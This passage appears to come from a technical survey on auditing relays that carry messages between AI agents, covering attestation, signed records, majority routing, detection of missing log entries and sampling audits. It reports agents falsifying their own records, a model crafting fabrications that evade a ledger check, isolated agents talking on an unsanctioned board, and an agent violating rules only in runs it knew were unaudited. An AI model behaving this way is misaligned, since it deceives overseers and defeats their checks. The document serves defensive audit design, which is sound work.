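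An auditor also gets little evidence about past messages. Even if all four checks succeed on the auditor's own connection to R, R may have sent A's connection to an ordinary server, so A has to make the checks itself. If A keeps the attestation, it shows that A connected to the approved program, but not what A sent. The enclave keeps no message log, and R's usage records remain unprotected.

### Adding a signed record of each exchange

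*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* describes an attested gateway that leaves lasting evidence. The customer first states which model providers the gateway may use, at what prices, and when it may switch between them. For example, a customer might allow a second provider only after the first has timed out.

When the reply is complete, the enclave program signs a record that lists every attempt, the usage the provider reported, the charge, and hashes of the request and the complete reply. The customer compares this record with its own copies and conditions. In one test, the researchers removed a failed first attempt from the record, so that the gateway appeared to have gone straight to the second provider. The customer's software rejected the record, although the reply looked normal.

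An auditor can repeat the comparison later if the customer kept the request, the conditions, the reply and the attestation. But the record does not show which model the provider ran. R's ordinary server can also withhold the record. If it does, the customer cannot confirm the reply and the auditor has no record of the exchange, so the design does not guarantee a complete log.

The protection added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when requests arrived one at a time. The researchers measured this on an Apple computer without an enclave, so the figure cannot be compared with the 5.7 milliseconds for AEGIS. They also completed 30 live requests through Nitro Enclaves, each with a single permitted provider. They tested switching between providers only with simulated providers.

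### When the operator holds the machine

Attestation is reliable only if nobody tampers with the hardware. Since 2025, researchers have published practical attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secrets from its enclaves. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. On some Intel systems, the secrets include the key that signs attestations. A relay operator with that key could run any program and forge an attestation for the audited one, so all four of A's checks would succeed even if R changed the price.

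Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access, according to SecurityWeek. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that under its security model, users trust the company that houses the machine not to attack the hardware, but do not trust the software the company runs on it. That may be reasonable with a large cloud company, but not when R owns the server, because the auditor would then be trusting the company under audit.

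*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes proving who manages the machine rather than waiting for hardware that resists these attacks, which Sakurai considers unrealistic. Each processor has a unique identifier. A trusted organisation, such as a cloud company, signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine it guards, and the client checks that the identifier in the attestation has such a certificate. R could not pose as one of those machines even with a key stolen from its own server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

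Other proposals differ mainly in who can vouch for a machine:

- Intel's scheme lets any owner sign for its machines, but covers only Intel processors.
- AMD's scheme also identifies who runs the machine, but is meant for cloud companies.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, and its members vote on additions.
- Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with one from a separate security chip that the cloud company certifies.

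In each case the auditor has to trust the organisation that guards the machine, so a certificate that R issued for its own server would be worthless.

Physical security is not always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys on one older generation of AMD server processors. An auditor can refuse attestations from affected processors, but only once the weakness is known.

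The prototypes of AEGIS and the gateway with signed records both run in Amazon's cloud, where R rents the machine and has no physical access to it, so physical attacks by R are much less likely. Trail of Bits points out that this also makes Amazon a central point of trust. That would be a problem if Amazon had a stake in the deal between A and B.

### AEX: signing each permitted change

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes signed records that need no special hardware. AEX adds a signed statement to a language-model service's ordinary JSON reply. The statement contains a hash of the client's request (the request commitment) and a hash of the reply (the output commitment).

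The client can commit to the whole request, to everything except certain fields, or to only certain fields. If the client lists a field but leaves it out of the request, the commitment records that it was absent, so a relay cannot insert a value there without detection. The client can also add a random number, which makes it harder to guess a short request from its hash.

Many services stream a reply in pieces. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request:

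c_0 = H(r, e)

c_i = H(c_(i-1), H(i, piece_i))

Here r is the request commitment and e is the commitment to the request after any permitted changes. If nobody changed the request, e equals r. (The full formulas also include fixed labels that keep different kinds of hashes apart.)

Suppose B replies in three pieces: "400 units", "at $12.50" and "shipping Friday". The last message carries a signature over c_3, so R cannot change, swap or remove a piece unnoticed. If R cuts off the end, the final signature is missing and the client treats the reply as incomplete. The chain starts from the request, so R also cannot attach the reply to a different order.

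AEX also covers relays that have permission to change a message. Suppose R removes a phone number from A's request before forwarding it. R signs a record containing the request's hash before and after the change and the name of the policy it applied. If another relay then adds a standard instruction, its record must start with the hash that ended R's record. The records must form an unbroken chain from A's original request to the final version. Replies work the same way, except that the chain starts with a signature from the service that wrote the reply.

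These records show who declared a change, but not whether the change followed the policy. R could sign a record under the policy "remove phone numbers" and also raise the price. To check, an auditor needs the text from before and after the change, perhaps from A and B, and must compare the differences with what the policy allows.

The value of AEX therefore depends on who signs. If B signs its original reply, R cannot alter it without breaking the chain or signing a record of the change. If R is the only signer, it can sign a false reply. R could not later deny sending that reply, but its signature would not show what B wrote. Guan acknowledges that AEX offers no protection when the client trusts a malicious signer.

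The main practical objection, raised by Xie and colleagues, is that signing schemes need the provider's cooperation and let the client check a reply only after receiving it. A coding agent might already have run a command from the first part of the reply by the time the final signature arrives. Guan partly addresses the delay by letting the service sign the chain at intermediate points, but if a relay has changed the reply, the client still has to wait for the end.

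Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a gateway, two relays that rewrote requests, and a simulated model provider. All 29 unit tests, 25 integration tests and 6 browser tests passed, including cases with altered and cut-off replies. In 100 timed runs without tampering, every reply verified, and the median checking time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across scenarios. The tests show that the protocol can work as designed, but they did not involve a commercial provider or a second, independently written version of the software.

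### MIRROR: comparing copies from several routes

In MIRROR, the majority-vote scheme by Lun and colleagues, A writes the order once, in canonical form, and sends it to B over an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1, each of which might be a different relay company. The full message m and its hash H(m) go over t + 1 routes, and only the hash goes over the other t. B accepts a hash only if it arrives over more than half of all k routes, and a route that delivers nothing still counts toward k. B then takes the message from any route whose copy matches that hash.

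Suppose that an attacker controls c routes and that A, B and the other routes are honest. If c < k/2, B receives the right message:

1. The honest routes number k − c, which is more than k/2, and all of them report H(m).
2. Two different hashes cannot both have more than half the votes, so H(m) wins.
3. The attacker cannot attach another text to H(m), because finding a different message with that hash is infeasible.
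4. Since c is at most t and t + 1 routes carry the full message, at least one honest route delivers m.

If c > k/2, the attacker controls at least t + 1 routes and can report the hash of a false message on all of them. Only t routes carry only a hash, so at least one of the attacker's routes can also deliver the false text, which B then accepts. Because k is odd, a tie is impossible, so the protection fails exactly when the attacker controls a majority of the routes.

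With five routes, it takes three dishonest ones to change the price. Outages also leave fewer honest routes to form a majority. If one route is dishonest and another is down, the remaining three are still a majority. If a second route goes down, the dishonest one can block the order but cannot replace it.

Routes that belong to the same company are likely to fail together, so the number of companies matters more than the number of routes. Suppose A uses five routes, two run by X, two by Y and one by Z. If only X is dishonest, B receives $13.50 twice and $12.50 three times, and accepts the right price, $12.50. B also accepts the right price if only Y or only Z is dishonest. But any two providers together control at least three routes, so they can get the false price accepted.

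A may also misjudge which routes are independent. If X and Y secretly resell the same service, whoever controls that service controls four of the five routes. Lun and colleagues consider it an open question whether real providers fail independently.

### Attack rates with and without MIRROR

Lun and colleagues tested three frameworks for building groups of agents. The attacker rewrote messages in transit to change the answer to a multiple-choice question or to insert a malicious function into a program. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded without any defence. The figures for AutoGen and CAMEL are averages over four ways of connecting the agents, and those for MetaGPT come from a single chain of agents.

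| Framework | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CAMEL | 30.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| MetaGPT | Not tested | 100% | 90% |

The averages combine very different results. On multiple-choice questions, attacks on CAMEL succeeded 1.4% of the time when the agents were arranged in a tree and 89.8% when they were arranged in a chain. The researchers had to rebuild the attack from a published description, so they treat the rates as approximate.

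With MIRROR and five routes, the attack success rate was 0% in every test where the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes. In the test that varied the attacker's share, the rate rose to 100% when the attacker controlled three routes. Both results follow from the counting rule, as Lun and colleagues say. All five routes were requests to the same backend, and the researchers chose which ones the attacker controlled. In real use, whoever ran such a backend could alter all five copies. The tests are useful for finding programming mistakes, but they do not show that anyone can obtain five independent routes. They also did not measure the delay from waiting for several copies.

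### What an auditor can keep

The designs also differ in what they ask of A and B, and in what remains after the message has arrived:

| Design | Who has to be trustworthy | Cost in tests | Changes for A and B | Evidence for an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The hardware maker, whoever guards the machine and whoever reviewed the code | 5.7 ms for a small request | A runs a checking program; B changes nothing | The published code and its measurement, but no record of individual messages |
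| Attested gateway with signed records | The same parties as for AEGIS | 0.442 ms, without an enclave | A states its conditions and keeps its copies; B changes nothing | A signed record of each completed exchange, unless R withholds it |
| AEX | Everyone who signs | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to check a reply | A checks signatures; B has to sign if R is not trusted | Signed hashes of the request, the reply and each declared change |
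| MIRROR | A, B and a majority of the routes | Three full copies and two hashes with five routes; delay not measured | Both need new software and access to several relays | None that the auditor can verify independently |

MIRROR protects B at delivery. B can save the five reports but can't use them to prove anything to others later, because they are unsigned and B could have invented them. MIRROR also reveals the full order to three relays instead of one. Lun and colleagues recommend end-to-end signatures where the agents already have keys, since a signature exposes tampering even on a single route.

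For the order between A and B, signatures from both would give the auditor better evidence than AEGIS or MIRROR. The other designs are more useful when B refuses to sign anything, as most model providers might, or when R has to change the message. The designs can also be combined. Guan suggests that an enclave could sign AEX records, which would help when R is otherwise the only signer, because the signature would then come from a program the auditor has read.

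An enclave's records can become unreliable if someone later extracts the attestation key and uses it to forge records of past exchanges. R can guard against this by entering each record in a log and having witnesses sign the log's checkpoints. After a theft, the auditor could still rely on records covered by a checkpoint that was witnessed before the theft, but would have to treat the rest as doubtful.

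## How can an auditor find messages that were never logged?

An auditor has to compare the relay's log with a record that the relay's operator did not write, such as the sender's own message numbering or another party's list of messages. Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect the entries in the log, but those checks still succeed if the relay never logs an agent's message.

### How an intact log loses messages

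Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder, the tamper-evident log described earlier, to protect the events that reach it. They explicitly do not aim to ensure that every event reaches it.

A log can lose entries without anyone cheating. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a security layer that writes each decision about an agent's commands to a log. The log was complete when one process wrote at a time. With two processes writing at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight, 31.32% did. After a lock was added to the file, no records were lost in any later test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

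Some software leaves messages out because of how it works. A harness, the program that runs an agent, is itself a relay because it passes messages between the language model and its tools and records them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, with GPT-5.5 as the model. The saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent, and 19 of the 28 runs had at least one missing. In most cases the model had sent several calls in one reply. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it rejects the reply and asks again. It records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the saved record looks complete and orderly.

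### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no amount of checking R's own log can settle whether it is complete. Applied to A's orders, the argument has five steps:

1. In one possible history, A sent three orders and R logged all three.
2. In another, A sent four orders and R left out the fourth.
3. R's log is identical in both histories, including its hashes, signatures and checkpoints, because R computed them from the same three entries.
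4. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both.
5. "R logged everything" is true in the first history and false in the second, so the auditor can neither confirm nor reject it without risking an error.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of a certain kind followed a policy. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and each one complied. It is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

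An auditor needs much less evidence to disprove the claim "R logged everything" than to support it. If A has R's signed receipt for an order that R's log should contain but does not, that one order disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that R does not control and that would have revealed any missing order.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record what passes through them. If the audited party could also invent entries, more histories would fit a given log, so the auditor still could not confirm that the log was complete.

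A more practical objection is that these verdicts don't include "probably complete". Zhao borrows the structure of a financial audit but leaves out its methods for accepting less than certainty, such as sampling, which the next section covers.

### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before each one was sent, a person must have approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs its emails, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

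Suppose an agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no permission for the fourth. The agent may have sent an unapproved email and hidden it, the log may have lost the entry through a fault, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The auditor can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

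Two other emails in the case have different outcomes. One appears in both the agent's log and the gateway's, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, records no approval for it. That email contradicts the claim about March, whatever else is missing. For the other, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao treats this email as undecidable because, with that log lost, a missing record of approval does not mean that nobody approved it. The lost log is a separate finding about poor record-keeping.

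If agent B has an order from agent A that is not in relay R's log, R may have left it out, or A may have sent it to B by another route. R's signed receipt for the order would show that it went through R.

### Comparing a record with an outside ledger

Zhao did not test the method on real records. Dai and colleagues did something similar with five coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. They first checked 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. They then built a second record, which they call the ledger, at two points that a harness cannot avoid:

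- Between the harness and the language model, a logging proxy stores every request and reply.
- On the computer where the agent works, another recorder stores each process that starts, whether it succeeded, and each file that changes.

The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest row. A program compares the ledger with the harness's record by splitting the record into units, each of which is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. It looks for omissions, which are units in the ledger that are missing from the record. It also looks for units in the record that have no match in the ledger, because these were either invented or altered from something real.

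The five harnesses store their records in different formats, from a chat log to a database of events. Each format needed its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. Most also needed a few exemptions for text that never passes between harness and model, such as the output of a run's last command.

In the simplest test, the researchers gave aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write a false record while it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from whatever it wrote. Comparing the records with the ledger exposed all 28 as false.

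The other tests were closer to a real audit, because the program read one unfamiliar record at a time and each altered record had a single change. The table shows how many alterations the program found.

| Test | Omissions | Inventions | Changed text | Unaltered records flagged for inventions or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aider, falsified while running | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | Not tested | 0 of 28 |
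| Five formats, agents using DeepSeek V4 | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 1 of 115 |
| Three formats, agents using GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two formats, agents using GPT-5.5 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek test makes the program look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The GPT-5.5 results are stronger evidence, since the researchers set all the rules before those records existed. One exception is opencode, where their planned script found only three of eight omissions. It found all eight after they decoded the database export properly.

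The rules raised few false alarms but were still strict enough to detect discrepancies. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records in the three-format GPT-5.5 test, in each case because SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls.

Careful reading of the records could not replace the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs, and neither model could tell records with a missing reply from faithful ones. One called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones.

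### What the ledger can miss

Repeated text can hide an omission. In an earlier round of tests, the search for omissions missed 12 alterations because another copy of the same text survived elsewhere in the record. Likewise, if A sent two identical orders without sequence numbers and only one was logged, the search would miss the omission.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the text, not how many times. A one-line correction stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records. The researchers did not ask the model to hide omissions, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the comparison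 would find messages removed by someone who knew the rules.

A harness can also put the same false result in both records. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy stored the false result as well. The recorder on the agent's computer had the original failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs. For messages between companies, a similar check would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a delivery firm's record of the goods.

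Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in three formats, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the other two formats, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An auditor who suspects the ledger's operator cannot check the other 158.

The proxy added a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds to each call, and the stored ledger took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves. The results show that the comparison can work on varied records, but not how it would perform over months of traffic between companies.

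### Numbering the messages

Numbering lets an auditor find some omissions without a second copy of the messages. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose placing recorders at five points an agent must pass to act: calls to a language model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and task handoffs to other agents. The recorders are outside the agents' control and keep their signing keys in attested hardware. Each recorder numbers the entries on every channel separately and links them in a hash chain.

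Suppose agent A sends agent B six messages through relay R on Monday, numbered 1 to 6, and R's log contains only 1, 2, 3 and 5. An auditor can see the gap at 4 as soon as message 5 arrives. Each pair of agents needs its own series of numbers. If A used one series for all its partners, an auditor who saw only A's messages to B could not tell whether number 4 was missing or had gone to someone else.

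If R assigns the sequence numbers, it can drop A's fourth message and give the number 4 to the fifth, leaving no gap. A prevents this by signing a sequence number as part of each message. HANSARD instead relies on recorders that the agents cannot influence. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that exposing a dishonest recorder requires other organisations' records, because one organisation's records alone would not reveal the inconsistency. They would accept a finding that names a responsible party only if independent recorders in different organisations support it.

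An auditor also cannot tell from the numbers within a channel that a whole channel is missing. In HANSARD, before the system starts, the operator signs and publishes a list of the channels it records and any it knows it does not record. An auditor can then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody promised to keep. Nobody has yet built HANSARD, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether it would be affordable at full scale.

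### Losing the last message

An auditor can tell that message 4 is missing because R's log includes message 5. If message 6 was A's last and R didn't log it, the log ends at 5 and looks complete.

Electronic trading systems detect missing messages by sending heartbeats, short messages with no business content. In the FIX trading protocol, each side sends a heartbeat when it has sent nothing else for an agreed interval. OnixS's *FIXT 1.1 : Heartbeat&lt;0&gt; message* explains that this helps identify when the last of a string of messages did not arrive. The sample heartbeat in CQG's *Heartbeat (MsgType=0)* has the sequence number 523. A receiver whose previous message was number 521 would know that 522 was missing.

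A could do the same by sending a signed heartbeat every hour, which R must log like any other message. If the next heartbeat is number 7 and R's log goes from 5 to 7, message 6 is missing. If R drops the heartbeat too, the auditor finds no message from A when a heartbeat was due. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many messages are missing, and a network failure would look the same. On a live FIX connection, a side that receives nothing sends a test request and treats the connection as lost if no answer comes, but an auditor who reads the log a month later can only ask A what happened.

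Heartbeats eventually stop, so A should end each session with a signed closing message. If that message is missing, the auditor should treat the session as possibly incomplete. *Auditable Agents* suggests similar start and end markers for the stages of an agent's work, because otherwise an auditor may not be able to tell whether a stage never happened or went unrecorded.

For Sello, the receipt protocol described earlier, *Notarized Agents* sketches a heartbeat mechanism that nobody has built. Selected services would send heartbeats at regular intervals whether or not the agent had called them, so missing heartbeats would suggest that someone was suppressing receipts. The agent's operator could block the heartbeats too, so the paper suggests sending some directly to the agent's owner.

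If R logs message 6 and later cuts off the end of its log, an auditor can use outside checkpoints to detect the deletion, unless R removed only entries added since the latest checkpoint. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) shortens the unprotected period between checkpoints by taking one at every iteration of an agent's work.

### Comparing lists and closing other routes

A second list can reveal the loss of the last message without waiting for a heartbeat. Suppose A, R and B have these records of Monday's messages:

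| Record | Messages |
|---|---|
| A's list of sent messages | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| R's log | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| B's list of received messages | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

B received message 4, so it was sent, and if R carried it, R failed to log it. Message 6 appears only on A's list. Either R dropped it or A listed it without sending it, and R's receipt would again show which. The auditor should also check R's log for messages that neither A nor B has. If the log contained such a message 7, R might have invented it.

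The lists need a shared identifier for each message, and different parties have to write the lists. If R also runs B's record-keeping, B's list adds little evidence. Zhao recommends naming a second party to keep a record of every important kind of action, and comparing the two records routinely rather than waiting for a dispute. To protect privacy, the second party's record should contain only what is needed for the comparison. For A's orders, that could be the sequence numbers and hashes.

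Even three matching lists cannot reveal a message that all three parties left out. An auditor can rule out such a message only if messages have no way to bypass logging. In the GPT-5.5 tests, Dai and colleagues placed each harness in a restricted network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and did not let it write to the proxy's part of the ledger. In the 84 runs in three formats, no connection succeeded by any other route.

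The companies behind A and B could similarly confine their agents to a gateway that an independent firm operates. If the agents' only exit is R, all their traffic must pass through R, but R could still fail to log it.

The table shows which methods would reveal each kind of omission from R's log. It applies when A signs its numbers and an independent firm records everything on the single path.

| What R's log lacks | Gap in A's numbers | Hourly heartbeat | B's list | Recorded single path |
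|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 4 of 6 | Yes, once 5 arrives | Yes | Yes, if B received it | Yes |
| Message 6, the last | No | Yes | Yes, if B received it | Yes |
| Message 6 and all later heartbeats | No | Shows only that something is wrong | Yes, if B received it | Yes |
| An extra message that A sent without a number | No | No | Yes, if B lists it | Yes |
| An extra message that A and B both conceal | No | No | No | Yes |
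| A message that A sent by another route | No | No | Yes, if B lists it | The path should block it |

Closing every other route is difficult in practice. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Sardianos and colleagues point out that a message on an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the log's numbering. An agent could also hide a second meaning in an ordinary message, and a complete record of the words would not reveal it.

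### Entries that a search leaves out

A message can also be logged but missing from what the auditor receives. Suppose the buyer searches a log for all the receipts of A's actions, and the log operator returns 10 of 20. *Notarized Agents* explains that each of the 10 will pass every check. Inclusion proofs show that those 10 receipts are in the log, but they don't show that the search returned every matching receipt.

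Entries may be missing from a buyer's search results because the operator withheld them on purpose, but there are also innocent causes. The search index may not cover the field the buyer searches by, or some receipts may be in a different log. The auditor's own software can lose entries too. Jing found that a program reading the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so it needed a separate check to count them.

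Sequence numbers also help here. If the search returns messages 1, 2, 3 and 5, the auditor knows to ask about 4, but can't tell whether R failed to log it or is withholding it. *Notarized Agents* lists three ways to make searches more reliable, but Sello does not yet provide any of them.

One option is for the operator to sign a statement that its answer includes every match in the log at a given length. If someone later produces a matching receipt that the answer left out, with an inclusion proof for a log of that length, the receipt and the signed statement together prove that the answer was false. But this helps only if somebody else has the missing receipt.

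The auditor can also download the whole log and search it locally. The auditor recomputes the Merkle root from all the entries and compares it with the root in a witnessed checkpoint. If the roots match, the operator has left nothing out of the download. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, a log of a million entries would be about 467 megabytes, which is manageable for an occasional audit but wasteful for a buyer looking for 20 receipts.

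Finally, services can submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the buyer can search all of them. The buyer then misses a receipt only if every log that holds it omits it from the results. This makes more work for the services, and it does not help if a service never submits the receipt to any log.

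## What can an auditor conclude from a sample?

An auditor who checks a few hundred randomly chosen messages can learn whether a relay frequently alters messages. A sample of that size will usually miss rare alterations, and it cannot show that any particular unchecked message is intact. Even the conclusion about frequent alterations holds only if the relay could not predict which messages the auditor would check.

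### The chance of finding an altered message

Suppose R has altered a share p of the messages in its log. The auditor picks n messages at random and can recognise any alteration. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered message is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of messages altered | 300 checks | 460 checks | 10,000 checks |
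|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 4.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 0.05% | 1% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 460 checks work about as well on ten billion messages as on ten thousand. An auditor who never picks the same message twice does slightly better than the table shows.

Spot checks of this kind are an established way to test cloud storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can check that a server still holds a file without downloading it. The client divides the file into blocks, computes a tag for each with a secret key, and uploads the blocks and tags. Later it picks some blocks at random, and the server has to compute a short proof from those blocks and their tags. An expanded version, *Remote Data Checking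 Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks. If the server has corrupted 1% of them, 460 random checks reveal the corruption with a probability above 99%.

Rare alterations are much harder to find. If R changed one message in a log of a million, the auditor would have to check 950,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding it. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks cannot detect a change to a single byte. They propose that the client add an error-correcting code before uploading the file. The client can then repair small losses, while any damage too large to repair affects so many blocks that a spot check will probably find it. The same code could help an auditor recover a log entry erased later. It would not help if R logged the wrong price from the start, because the code would preserve that price.

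### What a clean sample supports

If the auditor checks n messages and finds nothing wrong, the alteration rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a result unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, or 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000.

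In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) calculated a bound of this kind after giving a small language model coding tasks that had no correct solution. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 8% on the rate of hidden failures.

Even with a 1% bound, in a log of a million messages, 300 clean checks are compatible with as many as 10,000 altered ones. A's order could be among them unless the auditor happened to check it. The bound doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that R alters less than 1% of messages, because that probability would also depend on how trustworthy R seemed beforehand.

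The sample size also depends on whether the auditor is counting replies or relays. Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 replies, which would suggest an upper bound of about 0.09% on the share of replies containing it, but the replies came from only 20 relays. If some relays insert code and others never do, the relevant sample size is 20, and the upper bound on the share of malicious relays is about 14%. That bound also assumes the relays were chosen at random, and they were not.

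The bound is also too low if the comparison can miss an alteration. If it misses half of them, 300 checks are only as informative as 150, and the bound rises to 2%. A single confirmed alteration disproves the claim that R altered nothing. If the auditor finds one in 300 checks, the upper bound on the alteration rate is about 1.6%.

### Checking important messages more often

R has more to gain from changing a large order than from changing a routine status message. Suppose a log of a million messages includes 1,000 orders worth over $100,000 each, and R has altered ten of those orders and nothing else. A sample of 1,000 messages from the whole log would contain about one large order and have only a 1% chance of including an altered one.

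If the auditor instead uses 300 of the 1,000 checks on large orders, the chance of finding an altered one rises to 97%. If those 300 checks are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that R altered at most eight of the 1,000 large orders. If the other 700 checks are clean, the auditor can say with the same confidence that R altered at most about 0.43% of ordinary messages. The auditor could also check all 1,000 large orders and find out whether R altered any of them, but would then learn nothing about the rest of the log.

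Uneven sampling distorts the estimated alteration rate unless the auditor weights each altered message by one divided by its chance of selection. Each large order had a 30% chance of selection, so an altered one in the sample represents about 3.3 altered orders in the log. An altered ordinary message would represent about 1,430. If the auditor finds three altered large orders and no other alterations, the weighted estimate is ten in a million, or 0.001%. The unweighted estimate, three in 1,000, is 300 times as high.

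The auditor should take each order's value from A's or B's copy, because R could understate the value in its own copy to keep the order out of the more heavily sampled group. If R had access to the threshold, it could also concentrate its changes on orders just below it, such as those worth $99,000. Some changes, such as the loss of a payment condition, matter even in a cheap order, so every message should have some chance of selection.

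### Commit, select, open, compare

These calculations assume that R could not arrange for the selected messages to be the honest ones. The audit therefore has to follow a fixed order:

1. R commits to its log by giving the auditor a signed checkpoint that covers the whole audit period. A and B commit to their own lists of messages.
2. Someone draws a random number that nobody could have predicted, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into entry numbers.
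3. R opens the selected entries, sending the auditor each text with its inclusion proof.
4. The auditor compares each entry with A's and B's copies, and checks the signatures and receipts.

The random number could come from a public lottery held after R issues the checkpoint. If the auditor picked the entries privately, R could not confirm that the choice was random, and an auditor colluding with R could pick harmless ones. The entries need not be fully readable, and the next section covers ways to open them confidentially.

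Changing the order gives someone a way to cheat:

| Change to the procedure | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The auditor selects entries before R commits | R records the selected messages truthfully and falsifies others |
| R opens entries before the draw | R shows the auditor only honest entries |
| R learns which messages A and B kept before it commits | R falsifies only the messages that nobody else can check |
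| A commits to its list after the draw | A prepares a false copy of a selected message and blames R |

R may also refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost it. Ateniese and colleagues treat data as lost when a server fails to answer a challenge. The auditor should likewise count an unopened entry as a failed check, because otherwise R could withhold the entries it had falsified.

A sample from R's log also cannot include a message R never logged, so the auditor should sample A's and B's lists too and ask R for the matching entries.

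An auditor should not ask a language model to pick a random sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. In one test, four models chose review 78 times in 2,304 answers. All 78 choices fit a simple rule, such as picking request numbers divisible by 100 or identifiers below a certain value. When the requests had no identifiers, the models chose none of 384. Anyone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could avoid review.

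The auditor's selection can also leak through side effects, for example if a server responds more slowly during an audit. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated 500 runs of an agent, each with a 20% chance of being audited, and told the agent which runs the auditor would check. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all runs but in none of the checked ones, so the audit's estimate of the violation rate was zero, with an upper bound of 6.1%.

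In general, Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate can fall short of the true rate by up to (1 − e) × D. Here e is the share of runs the auditor checks, and D measures how well the agent can recognise those runs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the simulation, the limit was 0.8 × 1, or 80 percentage points. Checking more runs reduces this error but also narrows the stated margin of error, so the bound can still exclude the true rate. The safest remedy is to draw the sample after the agent has acted, when knowing which runs were selected no longer helps it. For R, that means after it has delivered the messages and issued the checkpoint.

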